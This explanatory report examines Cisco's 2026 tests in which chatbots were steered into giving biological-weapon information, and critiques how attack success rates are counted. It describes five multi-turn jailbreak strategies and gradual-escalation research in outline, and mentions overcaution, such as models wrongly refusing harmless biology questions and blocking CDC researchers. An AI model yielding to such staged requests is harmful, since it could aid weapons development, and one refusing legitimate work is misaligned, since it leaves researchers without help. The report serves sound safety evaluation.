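# Cisco's 2026 findings on AI chatbots and biological-weapon information

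## Background: chatbot safeguards and the Cisco reports of 2026

In late July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that security researchers at Cisco, the American networking company, had obtained information about biological weapons from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, three leading AI chatbots. The researchers got past each chatbot's restrictions within five exchanges. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, published on 27 July, includes both that account and success rates of 8% to 88% for attacks on 15 models. Those rates match the results that Conley and Chang (2026) had reported for Cisco two months earlier in *Proprietary Problems*. Because their tests covered many kinds of harmful request, including hate speech and profanity, the 88% is not the rate at which any chatbot gives out information about biological weapons.

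Here, "the May report" means the test of 15 models that Cisco published on 27 May 2026, and "the July demonstration" means the exercise on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the Journal described.

### How developers keep chatbots from giving dangerous answers

A chatbot consists of a language model and the software its developer puts around it. The model has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a conversation. Developers build safeguards into both the model and the software.

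In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on examples of requests that it should decline or answer only in outline. In the system card for GPT-5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model), OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse all requests for help with making weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on biological topics that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Such training changes which answers the model tends to give but does not reliably remove the underlying knowledge, so an unusually worded request can sometimes still bring it out.

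Filters are separate programs that read what the user sends and what the model is about to send back. OpenAI's filter for GPT-5 has two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which categorizes the reply and determines whether the user may see it. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of the biology content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the content it should have stopped. Roughly a third of its alarms were false, which OpenAI accepted so that the filter would miss less.

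OpenAI has since added another kind of filter. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three GPT-5.6 models now run with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If that activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the reply until a further check clears or blocks it.

Account monitoring covers a longer period. Automated systems and human reviewers check conversations for signs that someone is working towards a weapon, and OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account. In extreme cases it may notify the police. Monitoring is important to OpenAI's argument that its products are safe enough to release. The company expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with a series of problems, so it worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer of safeguards. OpenAI presents this expectation as a hypothesis. If it is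 right, one conversation that gets past the safeguards is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

People who use ChatGPT in a browser or an app meet all of these layers. Protection varies when other companies build products on a model through its programming interface, or API. Refusal training still applies because it is part of the model, but filters may not. According to *Safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who use Gemini, the adjustable filters for categories such as hate speech and dangerous content are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google keeps a smaller set of protections permanently active, and its *Understand and configure safety settings* lists dangerous weapons among the harms they cover.

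OpenAI, by contrast, applied its biology filter to all GPT-5 traffic, including traffic from API customers. Account monitoring is harder to extend to the API, because one customer may be passing on messages from many people whom OpenAI cannot tell apart. The company therefore introduced an identifier that customers can attach to each end user, which lets it block one person without cutting off the customer.

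A model accessed through an API may still have safeguards, but it can have far fewer than the consumer product of the same name. Conley and Chang state that they measured base models, and that their results do not describe finished products with content filters or custom instructions. Their rates probably reflect refusal training more than anything else. Safeguards outside the model can make a visible difference. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the largest GPT-5.6 model occasionally included potentially hazardous biological information in its answers when it ran without the API-level safeguards.

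### Turns, jailbreaks and attack success rates

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. A jailbreak is any way of wording or staging a request that gets a model to answer when it should refuse. In a single-turn attack, someone tries this with one prompt. In a multi-turn attack, they spread the attempt over several turns and adapt to the model's replies.

Chatbot developers need safeguards that check the whole conversation as well as each message, because a user can piece together restricted information from the answers to harmless questions. For example, a publisher might set up a chatbot to discuss a detective novel and instruct it never to reveal the murderer. A reader asks who did it, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks where each guest was at midnight, which guests lied to the inspector, and who is absent from the dinner in the last chapter. Each question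 is an ordinary one about the plot, so the chatbot answers, and the reader works out who the murderer is. A filter that checked each message separately would not have blocked these later questions.

Researchers summarise such tests with the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = (attempts that reached the attacker's goal ÷ all attempts) × 100%

In the May report each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The lowest single-turn rate, 2.19%, corresponds to about 44 successful prompts.

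An ASR depends heavily on what the testers count as a success. Cisco set out its rule in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The study counted an attack as successful whenever the model produced harmful or inappropriate content, revealed information such as its hidden instructions, or bypassed a restriction against misuse. An offensive joke and a set of dangerous instructions therefore counted equally. A second language model judged the responses, and the researchers warn that it may have counted some failed attacks as successful and missed some successful ones. The ASR also doesn't measure how accurate or useful an answer would have been to the person asking, which is most of what one would want to know about answers on biological weapons.

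### Why biology is hard to police

A chatbot can refuse to write racial abuse with little harm to anyone, but refusing to discuss how viruses spread or how laboratories grow them would keep useful information from students, doctors and vaccine developers. Biologists call such knowledge dual-use because the same facts and techniques can serve both medicine and weapons.

OpenAI sorts biological content into levels. Help that has hardly any legitimate purpose, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, counts as weaponization, and the model should always refuse it. General scientific explanation counts as low-risk, and the model may give it. The level between them, which OpenAI calls high-risk dual-use biology, covers assistance substantial enough to help someone design, modify or grow a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this level includes work on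 vaccines and other medicines. It is the difficult one because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker may send identical requests, and the model usually cannot check who is asking.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the company's compromise for the general public. The model should give enough high-level insight to support an expert's understanding, but withhold the step-by-step detail and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. Vetted organisations can apply for a less restricted version.

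Chatbot developers have to trade wrongful refusals of harmless questions against unsafe answers to dangerous ones, as OpenAI's own measurements show. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of a set of harmless biology questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the newer family, wrongly refused about 1%. Between the two models, the share of safe responses fell from 96.1% to 94.3% on the most severe requests and from 95.5% to 91.1% on dual-use requests. These scores cover refusal training alone, and OpenAI drew the test questions partly from deliberate attacks, so they are not failure rates for everyday use. They do show that the newer model is far more useful to biologists and slightly easier to misuse. Anthropic has had the opposite problem, with Claude's restrictions blocking researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The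 Next Web.

There is also disagreement over how much protection the knowledge barrier provides. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in July 2025 that materials are easier to obtain for biological threats than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Fortune). In a June 2025 post, OpenAI gave somewhat more weight to physical constraints, writing that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

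### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

News stories about the July demonstration mentioned that OpenAI rates its recent models "High" for biological risk. OpenAI, not a regulator, assigns this rating under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal policy for deciding when a model is capable enough to need special safeguards.

A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, so the definition does not cover people with no training. "Counterfactual" means that the assistance is compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers call the added ability uplift. A model would belong in the next category, Critical,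 if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole production process without human intervention once someone connected it to equipment.

OpenAI commits not to release a model rated High until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model rated Critical, it would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

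OpenAI has also applied the rating as a precaution. ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, became the first product at this level in July 2025. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, said at the time that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could guide a novice to severe biological harm. GPT-5 received the same rating that summer. OpenAI lowered it in the autumn, according to the Journal's investigation as summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. All three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI documented on 9 July 2026, carry the High rating.

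A High rating describes what a model could do for a user without safeguards, not the risk that remains once refusals, filters and account checks are in place. A jailbreak of a High model is more worrying than a jailbreak of a weaker one because OpenAI thinks the knowledge behind the High model's refusals might help a novice. Only an examination of the answers can show whether a particular jailbreak brought out that kind of knowledge.

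### The Cisco researchers and the order of events

The May report comes from Cisco's AI Threat Intelligence and Security Research team. Amy Chang, who leads the team, wrote it with Nicholas Conley, an AI Defense researcher. The July coverage quotes Chang.

Cisco sells AI Defense to companies that want to find weaknesses in their AI systems and protect them in operation, and the team used its testing component to study open-weight models. Cisco therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that a model's built-in safeguards are not enough. The company is open about this. In its summary of the May report, it argues that protection has to move outside the model and names AI Defense as a product that the findings should inform. This interest is a good reason to examine how the team chose its attacks and counted its successes, but it does not make the counts wrong.

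Cisco also works with Anthropic, one of the AI developers whose systems its team tests. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced in November that Cisco AI Defense would use an Anthropic model for red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

The main events fall within nine months:

- 5 November 2025: Cisco releases *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, its study of eight open-weight models. Multi-turn attacks succeed two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, a result that reaches the trade press through IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025).
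- 27 May 2026: Cisco publishes the May report, which extends the comparison to 15 closed models, available only through their developers' services.
- 25 July 2026: The Wall Street Journal publishes its investigation, which covers both the July demonstration and real users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in that organisation's log of AI incidents, bears the next day's date.
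- 27 July 2026: Other outlets take up the story. The Next Web combines the July demonstration with the percentages from the May report. Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, covers it for Digital Trends under a headline about "bioweapon recipes", a stronger phrase than The Next Web's "information about biological weapons".

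## What is known of the July demonstration

The Journal described the demonstration in its investigation of 25 July, *AI Chatbots Know How to Make Deadly Biological Weapons. Some Will Teach You.* According to The Next Web's summary of the investigation, Cisco's researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions, and the successful conversations took at most five turns. Chang concluded that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

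Chang's exact words are harder to find. The Next Web paraphrases them, and 金融界's *三款主流AI，五轮诱导，可泄露生物武器危险信息* (2026), a retelling on a Chinese financial site, quotes them in Chinese. It adds that the testers never made the sensitive request directly but approached the restricted subject through follow-up questions and changes of wording, which fits the description of gradual steering. But the site labels the article as AI-generated from third-party material, so the extra detail may only reword what other outlets had printed.

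The Next Web reports that experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers to real users "dangerously accurate", and puts the phrase in quotation marks. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, quotes the Journal's own sentence on the same point, which uses "deadly accurate". Perhaps the Journal used both. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of any retelling.

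"Within five turns" gives the length of the successful conversations, but not how many attempts it took to get one. The phrase would be accurate whether the researchers succeeded in their first conversation or after fifty failed ones. The Next Web nevertheless infers from the five turns that the gap between a model's intended and actual behaviour is "measured in sentences, not engineering cycles". That would follow only if most short conversations of this kind succeeded, and the article gives no count of them.

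Chang's remark is easier to defend, partly because it is such a weak claim. A model that failed once in a million conversations would still not be completely protected. The three successes are consistent with the remark, and so is the May report, in which every model failed at least some of the time. The remark doesn't indicate how much persistence an attacker would need, which is the more useful question.

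### What the accounts leave out

Cisco does not appear to have published its own report on the July demonstration, and secondhand accounts contain much less detail than the same team provided in May. Conley and Chang then gave the number of prompts, a margin of error for each model and a list of limitations. Cisco also keeps a public leaderboard of how models handle malicious prompts.

| Detail | What the retellings contain |
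|---|---|
| Products | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
| Model versions and settings | No information |
| Consumer product or API | Product names only |
| Length of the successful conversations | Within five turns |
| Number of conversations tried | No information |
| Number of failures | No information |
| Method | Gradual steering |
| Questions asked | No information |
| Content of the answers | "Information about biological weapons" |
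| Check of the answers by biologists | No information |
| Notice to the developers | No information |

Some of these gaps are justified, because publishing the questions or answers would give them to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But the number of attempts, the model versions and the outcome of an expert review would be of little use to an attacker and would help everyone else assess the demonstration.

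The version matters because ChatGPT has run on a series of models. OpenAI had documented its GPT-5.6 family only 16 days before the Journal's article, so the researchers may have tested those models or older ones. Settings can matter as much as the version. In the May report, one of xAI's Grok models resisted multi-turn attacks far better with its reasoning mode on than off.

The researchers may have used the consumer chatbots or an API, which affects which safeguards they defeated. If they used the chatbots, they got past the filters as well as the refusal training, which would make the July demonstration a harder test than the one in the May report. If they used an API, they may not have faced the filters. The product names suggest they used the chatbots, but journalists often call a model by the name of its chatbot.

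It is also unclear whether people or software held the conversations. Chang and Varakantam describe a Cisco product that automates this kind of work. A customer states in plain language what to test for, and the software devises attacks and adapts them to the target's responses. Such a program can run many conversations with little effort. If the researchers used something similar in July, the successes they reported could be a small fraction of many attempts.

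The largest gap is what the answers contained. "Information about biological weapons" could mean the history of a state weapons programme, which any library holds, or laboratory instructions that a novice could follow. OpenAI's rules permit general scientific explanation, so a chatbot that gave only that would not have broken them. The Next Web's description of the exercise does not support the word "recipes" in Vivek's headline.

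No retelling mentions a biologist who examined the answers from the Cisco exercise. The experts cited by The Next Web reviewed other conversations, between ChatGPT and its users, and Pearl understands the Journal to mean real use, not deliberate tests. The Next Web reports their judgement in the paragraph after its account of the Cisco exercise, so readers could easily suppose that the experts had confirmed the danger of what Cisco obtained.

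The retellings also contain nothing about whether Cisco told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before the Journal published. With the transcripts, each company could have checked whether the answers broke its rules, whether its filters had flagged the conversations, and whether its account monitoring would have caught the user later. According to Pearl, OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. That reply covers OpenAI's safeguards in general and doesn't address the Cisco conversations.

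### Where the 88% comes from

The Next Web's headline presents as a single finding that no AI model fully resists queries about biological weapons and that attack success rates "hit 88%". The article itself connects these claims more loosely. One sentence describes the five-turn exercise and credits it to the Journal, and the next gives Chang's remark. A third says, without naming a source, that the team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with success rates from 8% to 88%.

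Everything in that third sentence matches the May report. Conley and Chang tested 15 models from those five developers, and the models' multi-turn rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the numbers on the day of publication, and CFO Dive listed the same five developers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* rounded the extremes to about 8% and 88%.

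The highest rate, 88.30%, was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, and the lowest, 7.89%, was for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither developer's chatbot featured in the July demonstration. The 88% figure is therefore not a rate for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and it does not measure how often chatbots gave up weapons information. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did have a high rate, 73.35%, but no model from OpenAI or Anthropic reached 25%.

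The May report's written results give no rate for biological weapons, so they offer no better number to replace the 88%. Rates varied widely by subject. Across all 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.33% of the time in the category "murder" and 3.70% of the time in "bomb threats", so a model's overall rate is a poor guide to its behaviour on any one subject. Conley and Chang usually ran only five attacks per model in each category, and with five attacks, a single success or failure changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

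Nothing in Cisco's May results matches the "five turns" of the July demonstration. Conley and Chang mention five-turn conversations only when they cite other teams, one of which built an automated attacker that succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns. This is some evidence that the July demonstration was separate from the May tests, although the same team may well have used similar methods in both.

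It is unclear who first combined Cisco's May figures with the July demonstration. The Journal may have printed them together, since Chang worked on the May report and commented on the July exercise, or The Next Web may have added the figures from Cisco's report. Several other retellings lack them. 金融界 describes the demonstration without the 15 models or the 88%. Neither Pearl's summary of the Journal's article nor Digi.no's Norwegian account, *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), mentions Cisco or a success rate. These omissions make it only slightly more likely that the figures came from outside the Journal's article, because short summaries leave out a great deal.

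### A failure and a failure rate

A single conversation in which a chatbot gives out information about biological weapons disproves the claim that it never does, however long the researchers took to find that conversation. If the Journal's report is accurate, the July demonstration produced such a conversation with each of three leading products.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's internal testing had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. The July demonstration showed that outsiders could still do something similar in 2026 with the products of three companies.

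To say how often the safeguards fail, one also needs the number of attempts. Suppose that every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that no attempt affects any other. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a chatbot resists 90% of attempts (*p* = 0.1), the probability that it resists 20 in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An attacker who tries 20 times therefore succeeds at least once about 88% of the time. This figure comes from the numbers chosen for the example and is unrelated to Cisco's 88%, which is the share of individual attacks that succeeded against one model. With 20 attempts at each of three such chatbots, the attacker would succeed at least once against all three about 68% of the time.

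A much safer chatbot could lead to the same headline. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in 20 attempts, but it climbs back to 88% in 210. A team that keeps trying until something works, and then reports what worked, will eventually get a success from any chatbot that sometimes fails.

Even a success on the first attempt would not establish that a chatbot fails often, since one that fails 5% of the time will fail on the first attempt in one case out of 20. If the researchers had made exactly one attempt at each of the three chatbots and succeeded every time, that would be strong evidence against a shared failure rate of a few percent, but it would still be compatible with a rate of about 37%, since 0.37³ is roughly 0.05.

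Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Attackers learn, and they usually try a different approach after one fails. If the chance of success began at 10% and rose by one percentage point with each attempt, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time.

Repeated attempts also may not be independent. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the time because one request in ten always gets through and the other nine never do. An attacker who repeats one particular request 20 times then has a 10% chance of success, rather than the 88% chance that independent attempts would give. Biological requests may well behave like this, because developers guard some subjects much more closely than others, but the July demonstration doesn't show whether they do. Where repetition does help, account monitoring would lower the chance of success if the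 developer banned the attacker after the first few attempts.

Measuring the rate would take a different kind of exercise. The testers would fix the model version, choose a set of biological questions in advance, decide with biologists what counts as a dangerous answer, and then report every attempt, including the failures. They would also need a fair number of attempts. With the approximation that Conley and Chang use for their margins of error, the 95% margin around a measured rate is:

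margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Measuring a failure rate near 10% to within three percentage points requires about 384 independent attempts on each chatbot. The result would still apply only to the questions and methods the testers had chosen. Conley and Chang caution that their team deliberately included difficult prompts, so their rates do not estimate how often such failures occur in the real world.

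## How multi-turn attacks work and how Cisco measured them

Cisco's researchers relied on multi-turn conversations in both of their 2026 exercises. A model that refuses a direct request may give the same information over a longer exchange, as in the detective novel example. By the end, the attacker may need only a short follow-up question, because the earlier conversation supplies most of its meaning.

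In Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026), Chang attributes the weakness to the fact that language models predict the next likely piece of text, and testing before release cannot rule out every unwanted result. That explains why a model sometimes fails, but not why a conversation would succeed when a single prompt doesn't.

### Why gradual requests get through

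The most direct evidence comes from measurements inside a model. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, a gradual-escalation attack, on two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. One had ordinary safety training. The other also had "circuit breakers", a defence that retrains the model so that harmful material produces different internal activity, which interrupts the answer.

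The team first ran 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges through each model, recorded the internal activity during the replies, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on exchanges it had not seen. The researchers then took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful attacks, kept the reply's wording fixed, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model read before it.

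As the researchers gave the model more of the conversation, the classifier marked less of the reply as harmful. Adding just one earlier turn usually caused the largest drop. With the full conversation, the model's internal activity during a harmful reply looked mostly like its activity during a harmless one. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request, the classifier again marked the same words as harmful.

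To test whether the model goes along because it has already agreed to smaller requests, the team pasted the whole earlier conversation into a single user message. This removed the markers showing that the model had written its own replies. The classifier's results hardly changed, so the accumulated text seems to matter much more than who wrote it.

This would also explain why a defence against single prompts can fail in conversation. In earlier tests by other researchers, a range of single-turn attacks averaged a 3.8% success rate against circuit breakers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks against the same defence, 54.2% succeeded. Part of that difference may be because each Crescendo attack had more chances to succeed. It could use up to ten turns and go back to try a different message up to ten times.

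The researchers offer their account only as a possible explanation. It rests on five conversations with one small model. The classifier was also trained on single exchanges, so some of the drop could be because long conversations differ from its training data. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on the closed models Cisco tested, because only the developers can record those models' internal activity.

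Training data may also be part of the explanation. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, suggest that developers train models to refuse using mostly short English conversations. Such training would include few examples in which the harm appears only in the sixth message. The weakness may also extend beyond safety. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models handled ordinary instructions much worse over several turns than in one, and others in which persuasion over several turns changed their stated positions.

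Persistence alone seems to achieve much less than concealment. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an automated attacker hold 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three attacks succeeded in the first round, and a fourth succeeded in the second after the attacker gave a different purpose for the request. In the other 11 conversations, the models mostly settled into refusal by the later rounds. The attacker had learned from single-turn examples and had instructions to keep pressing its goal, so its approach was closer to repeated asking than to gradual steering. Fifteen conversations are too few to settle the matter, but Singhania and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger tests. Across all their conversations, 54.7% of attacks succeeded within five turns, compared with only 6.64% where the model refused the first message.

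An attacker who avoids that first refusal therefore has a large advantage. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks for testing models, likewise contains prompts that look benign alone but work in sequence. It reports that success rises with the number of turns. However, it groups prompts by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so it compares different sets of prompts rather than the same conversations extended by more turns.

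### What the 71% figure measures

In its summary of the May report, Cisco supports its case for multi-turn testing by citing research showing a 71% increase in vulnerability after five-turn conversations. Singhania and colleagues at Amazon did the research, using software to hold the conversations in seven languages with six models from Meta, Mistral and Cohere.

In English, the share of conversations containing an unsafe reply rose from 21% after the first turn to 36% after the fifth. This is a relative increase of about 71%, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The calculation covers four models and leaves out the two smallest, which had performed poorly.

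The count is also cumulative. A conversation stays in the total once it has produced an unsafe reply, so the rate cannot fall, even if the model becomes more careful in later turns. The first turn produced an unsafe reply in 21% of conversations. Of those still safe after that, about 19% produced one in the next four turns, or roughly 5% per turn. The 71% therefore measures what an attacker gains from four extra chances, and does not show that the model becomes weaker with every message.

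Most of the gain came early. Across the languages, success grew by 30% to 40% in relative terms between the first and second turns, but only by 5% to 7% between the fourth and fifth. *SafeDialBench* (2025), another multi-turn safety test, describes a different pattern, in which harmless turns gradually push a model towards unsafe responses until it crosses a threshold. Perhaps the threshold matters in longer conversations, or for attacks that begin more innocently than those of Singhania and colleagues, many of which opened with messages that were already provocative.

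The 71% is good evidence that a single-turn test misses failures, but it can't be used to estimate multi-turn rates from single-turn rates for the models Cisco tested. In the May tests, the change from single-turn to multi-turn rates ranged from a ninefold increase to a large decrease across models. The Amazon team's tests also had no separate category for biological weapons.

### Cisco's five strategy families

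Conley and Chang sorted their multi-turn attacks into five families, which Network World describes in plain terms:

- **Role-play:** The attacker adopts a character or persona so that the request seems to belong to a different situation with different rules.
- **Misdirection:** The attacker uses vague or misleading language to hide what the request is really for.
- **Reframing a refusal:** After the model declines, the attacker presents a different identity or purpose and tries again.
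- **Splitting up information:** The attacker asks for the parts of a forbidden answer separately and puts them together afterwards.
- **Gradual escalation:** The attacker begins with harmless requests and makes each one go a little further than the last.

The detective-novel example in the background section belongs to the fourth family, though it could also fit the fifth if the questions came in the right order. The families overlap, and a human attacker would probably mix them. The raw data also contained a sixth family, "artifact", which Conley and Chang left out of the comparison because it had too few attacks.

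An attack's success depended much more on the model than on which of the five strategies the attacker used. Averaged over all 15 models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. For each strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points.

Conley and Chang conclude that developers should publish a rate for every strategy family, because an overall rate can hide a particular weakness. The differences they cite between models, 80 or 90 points within each family, support this only weakly. The models' overall multi-turn rates already differ by 80.41 points, so gaps of that size are roughly what one would expect if the same models were strong or weak against every family. A model that resists four strategies and fails against the fifth would be better evidence.

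The November 2025 study has milder examples of this. Chang and colleagues found that reframing a refusal was the most effective strategy against Microsoft's Phi-4 (60.71%) but the least effective against Mistral Large-2 (89.15%, compared with 95.00% for splitting up information). Role-play also ranked first in May but last in November, when a simple average over the eight open-weight models put all five strategies between about 62% and 66%. The May report therefore doesn't show that role-play is generally the most dangerous approach.

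### What the May tests consisted of

Conley and Chang gave every model the same set of single prompts. For the multi-turn tests, they used the same software and bank of attacks for every model, but the individual messages differed because the attacker adapted to each model's replies. The count of 15 models includes xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off.

| | Single-turn tests | Multi-turn tests |
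|---|---|---|
| All models | 30,090 prompts | 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations |
| Each model | 2,006 prompts | About 466 attacks in about 97 conversations |
| Unit for the success rate | Prompt | Attack |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing success rates. The underlying quantities must be ones that it makes sense to compare, and the test must measure them accurately. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Such a trial gives little evidence about which treatment is better, however many patients take part.

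Cisco's comparison between models meets the first condition fairly well, since all the models faced the same test. Its comparison between single-turn and multi-turn rates meets it less well. Amazon's three Nova models had multi-turn rates 26 to 35 percentage points below their single-turn rates, so the two tests must have differed in something besides the number of turns, such as the subjects, the quality of the prompts or the unit of counting. If both tests had pursued the same goals and counted success in the same way, extra turns could hardly have lowered the attacker's success rate, because the attacker could always open with the single prompt and continue only if it failed.

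Conley and Chang are right that a model's single-turn rate is a poor guide to its multi-turn rate, but the gap between the two rates does not measure the effect of conversation itself. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to keep the goals the same and vary only the number of turns.

One multi-turn attack may look better than another merely because it had more chances to succeed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares five such attacks only after fixing the number of turns, the number of retries and the amount of interaction with the target. Conley and Chang do not give the maximum number of turns or retries in the May tests, so their rates are hard to compare with those from other laboratories.

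### Counting attacks or conversations

The multi-turn rate in the May report is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, not the percentage of conversations, and the average conversation contained 4.8 attacks. If only the last of five attacks in a conversation succeeds, the rate is 20% counted by attack and 100% counted by conversation. Counting by conversation is probably better for judging whether a persistent attacker eventually gets an answer.

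The success rate per attack and the rate per conversation can differ greatly. Suppose a model has a 10% rate per attack, or about 47 successes in 466 attacks. If each success falls in a different conversation, 48% of the 97 conversations contain at least one. If the successes are concentrated in as few conversations as possible, only about 10% do. If every attack has an independent 10% chance of success, the share is about 40%. Conley and Chang publish no rate per conversation, so readers can't tell where in this range a model falls.

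*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, shows how much the counting rule can matter. The researchers pitted automated attackers against AI agents over several rounds. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, with the same attackers, targets and scenarios, the success rate was between 0% and 1%.

It is not entirely clear what an "attack" was in the May tests. Conley and Chang describe it as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which suggests one complete run of a strategy. The numbers are consistent with this. In November 2025, Chang and colleagues applied five strategies to each of 96 harmful goals, making 480 combinations. That is close to the 466 attacks per model in May, when the tests usually had five attacks per model in each harm category. A "conversation" in the May report may therefore be a group of about five separate runs at the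 same goal.

Cisco may instead use "conversation" to mean one continuous exchange and "attack" to mean a single attempt within it. This would fit the low success rate for gradual escalation, because its opening messages are harmless by design and cannot succeed. In November, when Cisco judged whether each whole conversation had reached its goal, gradual escalation was not the weakest strategy.

If an attack in the May study was a complete run, the May rates use much the same unit as the November rates, and comparing closed and open-weight models is reasonable. If it was one attempt within an exchange, the May rates would be lower for the same underlying weakness, and part of the closed models' apparent advantage would come from how attacks were counted. The first reading seems more likely, but Cisco could settle the question by defining the term.

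### How precise the rates are

Conley and Chang attach an approximate 95% margin to each model's rate and call it a half-width. It is the margin introduced in the previous section, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). Amazon's Nova Lite gives a convenient check. Its single-turn rate was 63.61% in 2,006 prompts:

1.96 × √(0.6361 × 0.3639 ÷ 2,006) ≈ 0.0211

The interval runs from 61.5% to 65.7%, a half-width of 2.11 percentage points. Conley and Chang report the same value, which is the largest half-width for any model in the single-turn tests.

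*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the formula treats the questions in a test as independent draws from a much larger population of possible questions. Related questions break that assumption. If a test asks ten questions about one passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong, so the test provides less information than ten unrelated questions would.

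The 466 multi-turn attacks on a model also contain less information than 466 unrelated attacks would, because attacks in one conversation share a goal. If a model has strong safeguards against that goal, all of the attacks will probably fail. If they are also part of one continuous exchange, an early refusal remains in the text that the model processes later. Singhania and colleagues found a 6.64% success rate after a first-turn refusal, which shows how strongly one reply can predict the rest.

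The size of the effect depends on how closely the outcomes agree. Let *m* be the number of attacks in each conversation and *ρ* the correlation between any two of their outcomes, where 0 means that one outcome gives no information about the other and 1 means that they always match. If all conversations are the same size, the half-width grows by this factor:

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 466 attacks and *m* = 4.8, this gives the following half-widths for two illustrative success rates:

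| Correlation within a conversation | Half-width at 10% success | Half-width at 25% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cisco's assumption) | ±2.7 pp | ±3.9 pp |
| 0.2 | ±3.6 pp | ±5.2 pp |
| 0.5 | ±4.6 pp | ±6.7 pp |
| 1 | ±6.0 pp | ±8.6 pp |

In the last row, each conversation provides only one piece of information, so the half-width is the same as for 97 independent attacks. The true correlation is unknown, but anyone with Cisco's individual results could calculate it. In three tests of reading and mathematics, Miller found that accounting for related questions multiplied the standard error, which determines the half-width, by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05.

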